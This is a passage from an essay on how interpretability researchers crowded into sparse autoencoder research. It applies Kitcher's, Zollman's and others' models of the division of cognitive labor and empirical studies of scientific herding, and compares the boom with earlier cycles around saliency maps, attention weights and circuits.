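Models of herding explain how a crowd can form without good evidence, but not how large a crowd the evidence would justify. Kitcher (1990) took up the second question in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* and pointed out that scientists who each choose reasonably can make up a community that works poorly. In his example, chemists can look for the structure of an important molecule by using X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. They all agree that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so they all use X-rays, and they are "still working on the problem" because only model-building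 could have solved it.

Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher suggests that the science benefited from their persistence, even if their belief in the theory was unreasonable. A researcher can also work on a theory without believing it, but he thinks this makes sense only if she considers what others are working on.

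In his model, each method's chance of success grows as more people work on it, and in the simplest version each newcomer adds less than the one before. Suppose 100 researchers can choose between two methods, of which at most one works. With n people, the more promising method succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) and the other with probability 0.2(1 − e^(−n/20)). If everybody works on the promising method, the hundredth person raises its chance of success by only 0.0002. If she worked alone on the other method instead, she would add almost 0.01, nearly fifty times as much.

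Kitcher's formula for the best number on the promising method is

```
n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k
```

where N is the number of researchers, p1 and p2 are the chances each method would have with unlimited staff, and k is the speed at which people add to those chances. With N = 100, p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.2 and k = 1/20, this gives 61. The table compares that split with some others. In the last column, a method with fewer than 70 people has no chance at all, and a larger team does as well as before.

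| People on the promising method / on the other | Chance that one succeeds | Chance if a method needs 70 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 85 / 15 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 61 / 39 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0 / 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An even split does almost as well as the best one, so a field doesn't need precise estimates of its methods' prospects to benefit from diversity. The size of the field matters more. With 22 researchers or fewer, everyone should work on the promising method. With 30, four should work on the other one, and with 300, 139 should. By this reasoning, the case for concentrating on SAEs weakened as the boom drew people in, even if the method's prospects stayed the same. Even if it made sense for the few dozen people working on superposition in 2023 to concentrate on one method, it might not have made sense for the much larger group in the summer of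 2024.

Several of Kitcher's assumptions fit SAEs badly. He treats the number of researchers as fixed, but many people who worked on SAEs would otherwise have worked outside interpretability. He assumes that researchers can recognise a correct answer, but for most of 2024 they could not tell whether an SAE was working. He also assumes that at most one method succeeds, but SAEs can be good for discovery while probes are good for detection. This last mismatch doesn't weaken the case for dividing the effort, because the community gains from having both methods.

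Whether too many researchers worked on SAEs depends largely on how fast returns fell as more people joined. The eight SAE designs that Kantamneni and colleagues compared barely differed at probing, which suggests that by late 2024 another person designing SAEs added little, but probing is only one use of SAEs. Plotting scores on several practical tasks against the number of people working on each method at the time would give a rough version of Kitcher's curves.

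### When a method needs a crowd

The advice reverses in the last column of the table, where no method can succeed with fewer than 70 people. A field of 100 can then support only one method, so it should put everyone on the more promising one. Splitting the field 61 to 39 guarantees failure. Kitcher considered a smoother version, in which returns grow slowly at first, speed up once a method has a critical mass of people, and then level off. He found that the field should divide if it can give both methods all the people they can use, and concentrate if it has too few people to do that for even one. Between those cases, the answer depends on how far apart the two methods' prospects are.

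With a threshold of 39 people instead of 70, the 61/39 split would still be best, but the field might never reach it. If everyone is working on the promising method, one person who leaves has no chance of succeeding alone, so nobody leaves. All 100 people could get stuck on the method with a 0.20 chance for the same reason. Banerjee likewise found that herding increases when a choice becomes more rewarding as more people make it, and that everyone makes the same choice when this effect is very strong.

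Kitcher's remedy relies on laboratory heads, who can take a whole group along when they change their minds. A large enough laboratory can get the neglected method past its threshold on its own, so some "local autocracy" can make a community more flexible. Interpretability groups have also changed direction together. Sharkey's group moved to weight decomposition, and Google DeepMind's team collectively decided to cut back its basic SAE research.

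SAEs had increasing returns, but mostly not of the kind that would justify having many researchers work on them. They needed a great deal of computing power, but ten people at Google could arrange that for everyone else, and the company's release of its SAEs made each new user's work easier. Supporters could argue that the many people who then inspected latents and improved the software together achieved something no small group could have. For weight decomposition, a small group was apparently enough to publish early results. If it takes far more people to make that method useful on large models, the threshold argument will look stronger than it does now. A record of how many people were working on each method when it first became useful would help test this argument. For probes, the number was very small.

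### Credit for being first

A central planner could assign 39 people to the less promising method, but researchers choose for themselves. Kitcher argues that their desire for credit can partly replace the planner. Suppose that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Each researcher then weighs a method's chance of success against the number of people using it. In the example, people leave the crowded method until the split is 85 to 15, when no one can gain by switching. The chance of success is then 0.70, which is lower than with the best split but higher than the 0.60 that results if everyone picks the more promising method.

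The priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it, works in a similar way. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) treats any scheme of scientific rewards as a way to divide resources among research programmes, and argues that the priority rule suits situations where a second success adds little to the first. Each member of a crowded programme has a poor chance of being first, so the rule should push newcomers elsewhere. Strevens's *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) describes the ideal outcome, in which researchers explore promising new ideas and fashionable, oversubscribed ones lose resources, and then examines ways the rule can fall short of it.

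Banerjee adds a larger reward for the first person to choose correctly, and gives academia as a realistic example. The bonus delays herding but doesn't end it. Suppose Ann and Ben have both taken up the new method, and the first person to choose the right one earns r times as much as someone who follows. With any bonus, Ben would have gone his own way if his signal had disagreed with Ann's, so Carla knows that both signals were favourable. The odds that the method is right are therefore 4 to 1, and an unfavourable signal of her own cuts them to 2 to 1. She then goes her own way only if r is more than 2. If she joins them because her signal was also favourable, Dan will act on a contrary signal only if r is more than 4.

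Credit does not seem to have discouraged researchers from joining the SAE boom. MATS's papers on SAEs and transcoders from the winter of 2023–24 received more citations than most of its other interpretability papers from that cohort. A method that allows many small improvements offers many chances to be first, so the priority rule can reward joining a crowd if the community counts each variation as a discovery. SAE researchers were not competing for a single discovery, such as the structure of a molecule. Comparing citations to SAE papers with citations to equally good papers on other interpretability topics, year by year, could test whether credit later pushed researchers away. If SAE papers kept a citation advantage through 2024, that would mean credit was still encouraging researchers to join the crowd.

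Institutions can do some of the balancing. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes scientific communities as responding to grants, prizes and prestige without any explicit plan. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, objects that an invisible hand only partly explains the division of labor, because institutions inside and outside science also shape who works on what. MATS's effort to limit its share of mechanistic interpretability was an institutional correction, although it did not extend to particular methods.

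### How much researchers should talk to one another

Researchers in Kitcher's model know the odds from the start, but those in the models of Kevin Zollman, a philosopher who studies how scientific communities are organised, have to learn them. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he considers scientists choosing between an old treatment whose success rate they know and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Those who think the new treatment is better try it on some patients and share the results with their contacts, and everyone who receives the results updates their beliefs correctly. Those who think it is worse stay with the old treatment and produce no new evidence about the new one. If the new treatment is better but everyone gives up on it, the community never finds out.

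Sharing results widely can lead a whole group to abandon the better option. Suppose ten doctors know that an old treatment works half the time and that a new one works either 55% or 45% of the time. The true rate is 55%, and each doctor starts out 60% confident of that. Each tries the new treatment on ten patients, then gives up on it if the results she knows of include at least three more failures than successes. If all ten share their results, there is about a 10% chance that bad luck in the 100 cases makes them all give up at once. If they sit in a ring and each sees only her own results and those of the two doctors beside her, each has about a 14% chance of giving up after this first round, but the chance that all ten do is well under 1%. Those who continue produce evidence that can persuade their neighbours to return to the new treatment.

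Zollman found the same trade-off in his simulations, where networks with fewer connections between researchers reached the truth more often but more slowly. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) begins with the history of stomach ulcers. After a large 1954 study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, researchers largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, which later turned out to be right. Zollman concluded that a community needs some temporary diversity of opinion. This diversity can come from limited contact or from stubbornness, but too much of both keeps a community divided long after the evidence is clear.

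Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that sparse contact helps only when the question is hard, with few researchers, small samples and treatments that differ very little. Otherwise a well-connected group is about as reliable and learns faster. The example fits their account, because if each doctor tried the new treatment on 100 patients instead of 10, the chance that a fully connected group would give up on it after the first round would fall from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 2,000.

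The forum-based interpretability community was close to fully connected. Its members read the same posts, and a striking result could reach nearly everyone within a day. Academic language researchers were less connected to it, and Potts's group at Stanford kept developing DAS through the boom. This fits Zollman's picture, in which separate groups keep different approaches in development, although it isn't known whether closer contact would have changed what the academic researchers worked on.

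Zollman's model describes a community that abandons a good option after a few bad results, so it is more worrying for the retreat from SAEs than for the boom. The probing evidence against SAEs is fairly safe from this worry because it covers 113 datasets and other groups found much the same thing. That puts it in the range where, according to Rosenstock and colleagues, fast communication does little harm. The evidence on using SAEs for discovery consists of a few cases, and researchers may have stopped too early if they took one team's disappointing results as settling that question too. Companies and academic language researchers are still working on SAEs, so new evidence is arriving. If they report discoveries that simpler methods miss, and the people who left don't return, the worry will have been justified.

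### Searching an unknown landscape

In all these models, researchers choose between known options. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, wanted to include the search for new ones. In his description of the project, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg explains that each point on a landscape represents a research approach, whose epistemic payoff scientists discover only by exploring. He also notes that he and Muldoon had criticised Kitcher's and Strevens's models, partly because real scientists rarely know how everyone else has divided up the work.

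In the simulation, scientists start at random places on a grid with two hills and move to neighbouring approaches. One group ignores what others have done and tries to climb. "Followers" prefer approaches that somebody has already tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. Followers alone do badly because they tend to repeat what other followers have done. Adding a few mavericks leads them to do much more, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of the two is ideal in many research domains.

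Critics found problems in the model's design. Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson (2015) argued that the conclusion about mixed populations came from errors in the model, and that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. They also tested more complicated landscapes and doubted that learning from others helps much there. Johanna Thoma (2015) objected that the original model implied everyone should be a maverick, which she attributed to implausible assumptions. In her version, scientists could move further than the next square, and combining explorers with people who build on others' work was beneficial as long as the scientists were not too inflexible or too ignorant of what others were doing.

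The models disagree about whether a field needs both types, and their answers depend on rules of movement that nobody has measured in real scientists. They still describe part of the SAE story well. Conjecture's team tried a neglected approach in 2022, many others then explored the area around it, and some of that team later moved to weight decomposition. The many papers that make small changes to SAE design look like the work of followers.

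These simulations assume that a scientist knows how good her current approach is, which was not true in SAE research. Researchers measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations, and that number kept improving while SAEs' usefulness for practical tasks hardly changed. Adding mavericks would not have fixed the measure, and a maverick who found a better approach might not have recognised it. The field can still test whether a better measure changes how researchers search. SAEBench has scored SAEs on several practical tasks since December 2024, and comparing new designs from before and after its release would show whether researchers began moving towards higher scores on those tasks.

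## Measurements of crowding in other sciences and in earlier interpretability work

Researchers have checked some of the formal models' assumptions about how people respond to one another's choices, using experiments and the publication records of large sciences. There is also evidence from within interpretability, where at least three earlier methods attracted many researchers and then faced a demanding test.

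### Copying in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, staged cascades with two urns. They chose one urn without telling the participants which, and each participant privately saw one ball drawn from it. Participants then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right. In the main version, the ball indicated the correct urn two times in three, the same reliability as the private signals of Ann, Ben and Carla in the earlier example. Cascades formed in roughly 70% of the rounds in which the early guesses made one possible, and several other laboratories have since produced them.

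Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that participants reasoned as the theory assumes. In the simplest version of the experiment, counting the earlier guesses gives the same answer as calculating the odds, so the results don't show which method participants used. Their own experiment gave little support to the idea that participants calculated the odds, and the rule "follow your own signal" explained the data much better. In Anderson and Holt's experiment, error rates rose as high as 50% when counting gave the wrong answer.

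*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind. The average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas a rational participant would do so at anything better than even odds. This reluctance costs the individual money but helps the group. If everyone in the earlier example were known to behave this way, nobody would start copying until one option had a lead of three. A lead that size gives odds of 8 to 1, so the crowd would settle on the right option eight times in nine, compared with five times in seven when everybody calculates correctly.

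These results make a pure information cascade a less likely explanation of the SAE boom. A researcher who had examined some latents and found them unconvincing would probably have needed strong evidence from others before ignoring that impression. But every participant in the urn experiments sees a ball, so the experiments don't cover people with no signal of their own, such as the many newcomers to interpretability who had tested nothing themselves.

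### Copying when quality is a matter of taste

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where about 14,000 visitors, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others went to one of eight separate copies of the site, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded each song. Every copy started with zero downloads, so the differences between them came from chance and copying.

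Showing the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, and both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads. One song ranked 26th among visitors who chose alone, but first in one copy of the site and 40th in another. Songs that did very well among visitors who chose alone rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the rest depended heavily on luck.

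In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts partway through the experiment, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Many songs kept some of their false popularity. The best ones recovered over time, but visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.

A very good method should therefore become popular and a useless one should not, while a middling one could become popular or remain little used depending on who took it up first. SAEs look like a middling case, since they have real uses but fall short of the original hopes. The comparison is limited because downloading a song takes little effort and no later experiment can prove a listener wrong, whereas a researcher spends months on a method and can test it.

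Data science is closer to interpretability. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists looked for better solutions to difficult statistical modelling problems. They varied how efficiently information could travel through each group. The groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions, which is consistent with Zollman's simulations. But in 256 earlier online experiments, where groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem while sharing solutions through different networks, the efficient networks did better. This evidence leaves open whether the interpretability forum's speed helped or hurt its members' search.

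### Safe and risky topics in biomedicine

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured how often scientists go beyond established research. Using almost 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, they linked two chemicals whenever an article's index entry listed both. They could then classify every later article by whether it repeated a known pair, linked two known chemicals for the first time, or introduced a new chemical.

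Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links repeated a known pair of chemicals, 12.4% joined known chemicals in a new pair, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. The number of untried pairs for each known pair rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Scientists' mix of choices hardly changed, so relative to the options available, they concentrated increasingly on established pairs.

Foster and colleagues also calculated whether this caution was rational. Articles that only repeated known pairs received 8.38 citations on average, those with a new pair 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. A scientist who cares only about citations should therefore try a new pair only if the project is at least 76% (8.38/11.00) as likely to be published as a safe one, and a new chemical only if it is at least 65% as likely. If a safe project has an 80% chance of publication, a new pair would need a 61% chance and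 a new chemical 52%. They thought the actual chances for risky projects were probably lower, which would make the safe choice better for an ordinary career. Winners of 137 scientific prizes took the risky options more often.

The analysis is weakest on the chance of failure, which Foster and colleagues had to guess because their data contained only published work. They also acknowledged that two chemicals can appear in the same article for incidental reasons. An article may report an important finding about two chemicals that others have already studied together, so a repeated pair does not always mean a repeated experiment.

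In biomedicine, the extra citations for unfamiliar topics should draw some researchers away from crowded ones. The SAE boom appears to differ, since citations among MATS's interpretability papers from the winter of 2023–24 favoured the crowded topic. One explanation is that SAEs were both novel and fashionable then, so newcomers didn't have to choose between a safe topic and an exciting one.

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, asked how much scientists' caution slows science as a whole. They modeled knowledge as a hidden network of relations between molecules, and each experiment as an attempt to uncover one link. They inferred biomedical scientists' actual strategy from millions of articles, then used a supercomputer to compare it with thousands of alternatives by counting the experiments each needed to uncover the same knowledge.

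Scientists stayed close to well-studied, central molecules and became more conservative as a field matured, while the efficient strategies did the opposite and grew bolder over time. UChicago Medicine's press release *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports that publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery in the model. In the release, Rzhetsky said that concentrating on a small area works for new fields, where many experiments have a high chance of finding a new connection, but becomes wasteful in well-established ones.

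If that holds outside biomedicine, it favours the early SAE boom, because almost everything about SAEs was unknown in late 2023. It counts against the later work on small design improvements.

Other studies of biology also suggest that scientists stay close to what is already familiar. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, followed three decades of discoveries about interactions between genes and between proteins in baker's yeast. Researchers preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (2022) found that scientists combine only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases. They combine facts faster when those facts started out close together in the citation network, so early discoveries steer later ones.

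He and Zhang also found that the most-studied parts of yeast biology changed far more often than chance would predict, and that important subjects tended to get attention first. A preference for familiar topics therefore doesn't necessarily keep a field focused on the same ones.

### Large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, and the 1.8 billion citations among them. They expected that when too many papers appear at once, readers can no longer judge each on its merits and rely on famous papers instead, while new ideas crowd one another out. The table gives their estimates for subjects of different sizes.

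| Papers published in the subject per year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| New papers among the most disruptive 5% overall | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to join the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | | under 1 year |

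Few new papers ever succeed in a large subject, even though the last row may look like good news for them. The ones that succeed rise at once instead of gaining readers gradually, which Chu and Evans take as a sign that people no longer discover them by following references. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when about 10,000 papers were published a year and 16.7% when 100,000 were.

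A strong canon may make a field grow, rather than growth producing the canon. Chu and Evans considered the possibility that young fields try many things until they settle on a productive canon, which then attracts more people. They found an effect of size beyond that of time, but could not rule out this explanation. The SAE boom is at least a small example of it, since the Anthropic paper came before most SAE researchers entered the area.

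A paper scores as disruptive on the disruption measure if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which makes later papers more likely to cite both and lowers scores even if science hasn't changed. This affects only the first two rows of the table. Chu and Evans also give a reason not to treat a stable citation ranking as a sign of stagnation. The most-cited article in molecular biology, which describes a way to measure protein, has held first place since 1982, and few people would call that subject stagnant.

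Interpretability is much too small for these estimates to apply directly. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues found 138 studies of SAEs in four years, while the smallest subjects in the table publish 1,000 papers a year. In subjects that small, the ranking of leading papers still changes a great deal. But SAE researchers also publish and compete for attention at machine learning conferences, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. A reviewer with many submissions to read can quickly see where an SAE paper fits, because she already knows the papers it cites.

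### When a leading scientist goes

Prominent scientists might also keep a field from changing. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used a text-matching algorithm to find the articles most similar to each scientist's recent papers and treated each set as a subfield. They then compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

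After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer articles in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years, the non-collaborators had made up for the collaborators' decline. Their gains were largest among highly cited work, with a rise of about 38% in articles in the top 1% by citations and no rise in the bottom quarter. Most of the growth came from articles that cited nothing else in the subfield, so the non-collaborators were bringing ideas from elsewhere.

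The star scientists don't seem to have kept others out by controlling funding or journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. Deaths suit this kind of study because they are rarely related to the state of a field, and the main results held for both sudden and expected deaths. Azoulay and colleagues still warned against applying the findings to sciences that organise collaboration differently.

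After Neel Nanda's team stepped back from SAEs, papers by academics with no visible connection to him kept coming. This resembles the pattern after a star scientist's death, although the decline on the forum had begun months before the team stepped back. Unlike the newcomers in biology, the new SAE authors are extending the first wave's approach, using the public tools and dictionaries it left behind. A closer parallel to the newcomers Azoulay and colleagues describe would be people outside the SAE community who bring other methods to the same questions, as the builders of activation verbalizers have done.

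### Concentration in AI research

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, measured the range of topics in AI papers and found that it had stopped growing in recent years. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range than academic papers, had more influence, and leaned towards deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing. Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, found that researchers working on most machine learning tasks had come to rely on fewer and fewer datasets, many from a few elite institutions.

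Both studies finished before the SAE boom, and neither looks at interpretability. They still suggest that the boom took place in a discipline where a few well-funded organisations already set much of the agenda and researchers were used to building on files those organisations released. They don't establish that this concentration slowed progress. Shared datasets make results comparable, and AI systems' performance rose sharply during the same years.

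Scientific fields often rise and then fall, so this pattern is not in itself a sign of trouble. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2022) used 1.5 million preprints to trace the growth and decline of fields, and found that 91% of the fields in its sample followed a Gumbel curve, which rises quickly and falls more slowly. Small teams of early-career researchers from varied backgrounds were typical of the early stages. A Gumbel curve peaks when about 37% of the total output has appeared. On LessWrong's list of SAE posts, about 40% had appeared by the middle of July 2024, the busiest month. One hand-tagged list is a rough test, and later posts will lower that share a little, but the boom on the forum looks similar in shape to those of most fields in the study.

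### Saliency maps

Interpretability had been through similar cycles before SAEs. In December 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman published a way to see which parts of an image mattered to a classifier. They calculated how much the score for a chosen label, such as "dog", would change if each pixel changed slightly, and drew the result as a picture. Many variations on these saliency maps followed, and several produced cleaner pictures that traced the dog's outline, which people found convincing.

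Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on what the classifier had learned. They replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains the classifier's decision should change drastically. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed. These two methods behaved much like edge detectors, which outline objects regardless of what the network has learned. The team also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which had no real relationship to the images, and some methods still produced maps similar to those from classifiers trained on the correct labels.

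The test took nearly five years to appear. Been Kim, who co-authored it, had also helped develop SmoothGrad, one of the methods it covered, so insiders did some of the checking here too.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the results of the original sanity checks depended partly on the choice of images. If an image contains only one object, the saliency maps of a trained network and a random network may both highlight it, so their similarity is weak evidence against the saliency method. Some of the original conclusions might therefore reflect the tasks more than the methods.

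People kept using saliency maps after 2018. Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight saliency methods on medical images and found that each failed at least one of their criteria for trustworthiness. The maps had spread to medical imaging, where the practical questions were urgent, and researchers there had to repeat the testing on their own data. SAEs have also moved into biology and speech since researchers on the forum backed away from them.

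### Attention weights

For each word a language model processes, its attention components give the other words weights that add up to one. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced a version for translation in September 2014 and displayed the weights as a grid, which showed sensible matches between French and English words. Researchers soon presented such weights as explanations. For example, if a model judged a film review negative and gave most of its attention to "dreadful", that word seemed to be the reason.

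Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (February 2019) reported that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of which words mattered. They also found that they could often change the weights for a single example a great deal while the prediction stayed almost the same. If two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, it is hard to see why either should count as the explanation.

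Wiegreffe and Pinter replied six months later with *Attention is not not Explanation*. On some of the datasets, a model that weighted every word equally did about as well, so attention contributed little there and those datasets couldn't settle the question. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each example separately, which gave them far more freedom than any trained model has. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to give the same predictions with different weights, those weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model. They argued that whether attention counts as explanation depends on what one means by explanation, and offered tests for deciding case by case.

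This debate took place almost entirely in the older, academic tradition of interpretability, which may help explain why critics from that tradition were not surprised by the problems with SAE latents.

Researchers still look at attention weights. In later work on circuits, they use a striking attention pattern as a clue to what a component does, then alter the component to test whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

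### Circuits in small models

In November 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues published *Interpretability in the Wild*, which described a circuit of 26 attention components in GPT-2 Small. The circuit identifies who receives an object in sentences where one person gives something to another. The result was exciting because the behaviour was natural and the model had not been built for the experiment. Others soon looked for circuits behind more behaviours and wrote programs to automate the search.

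Unlike the creators of saliency maps, Wang and colleagues supplied tests with their result. The main one, faithfulness, measures how much of the model's performance remains after a researcher disables everything outside the circuit. Researchers can disable a component in several ways, such as replacing its output with an average or with the output from another sentence. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly minor choices of this kind changed the scores considerably, so a circuit could look faithful under one procedure and poor under another.

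No single result undermined circuit analysis the way the weight randomisation test undermined Guided Backpropagation. By 2024, after the laborious Chinchilla study, many circuit researchers were turning to SAEs, which they hoped would provide better building blocks than whole attention components. Attribution graphs later combined the two lines of work.

### The cycles side by side

| Method | Start of excitement | Hard test | Gap | What researchers kept |
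|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | December 2013 | October 2018 | nearly 5 years | the methods that passed, such as Grad-CAM |
| Attention as explanation | September 2014 | February 2019 | about 4½ years | attention patterns as clues for further tests |
| Circuits in small language models | November 2022 | July 2024 | 20 months | tests that alter components, and the search for circuits |
| SAEs | October 2023 | January–March 2025 | 15–17 months | latents for discovery, and attribution graphs |

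The start dates are debatable. Researchers presented attention as an explanation only some time after 2014, and work on circuits in image models goes back to at least 2020. If we date SAEs from Conjecture's report in December 2022, the gap between their introduction and strong tests is a little over two years. Even so, researchers ran strong tests on SAEs much sooner than on saliency maps or attention. Public models, faster publication and more researchers probably all helped. Researchers testing SAEs could also borrow from earlier tests, as the random-weights check did from the 2018 work on saliency.

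That makes the remaining delay harder to excuse, because the saliency and attention debates had already given the field reason to ask for simple controls at once.

In all four cases, researchers kept using the method after they stopped accepting its output as an explanation without further checking. But four examples chosen because people remember them can't establish a rule. A list of fashions would leave out methods that passed their tests without attracting much attention, such as linear probes.

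### How far interpretability resembles biomedicine

SAE research is closest in size to the subfields studied by Azoulay and colleagues, which had about 76 related articles on average when the star scientist died. The survey of SAEs found 72 studies dated up to the end of 2025. Azoulay and colleagues measured small groups gathered around a leading scientist, and their finding that collaborators and outsiders respond differently probably transfers best.

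Biomedicine and interpretability differ in ways that matter more than size. Biomedical researchers mostly depend on long grants and slow journals, so they take years to change direction. In interpretability, a fellow can change topic between one three-month programme and the next, and a company can redirect a whole team in a day. Crowds should therefore form and break up faster than in medicine, which fits the dates of the SAE boom. Biomedicine also contains thousands of fairly separate subfields, so a fashion in one has little effect on most of the others. Interpretability has a few hundred people reading the same forum, so a fashion can spread through much more of the field.

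Biomedicine and interpretability differ most in how researchers know they have found something. When a biologist reports that one protein binds another, another laboratory can usually test the claim and get a clear answer, and the studies of biomedical networks rely on this when they count discoveries. In 2025, interpretability researchers were still arguing over what would count as success for an SAE. The biomedical figures on caution describe researchers who knew roughly what a discovery looked like and chose to pursue the safer ones.
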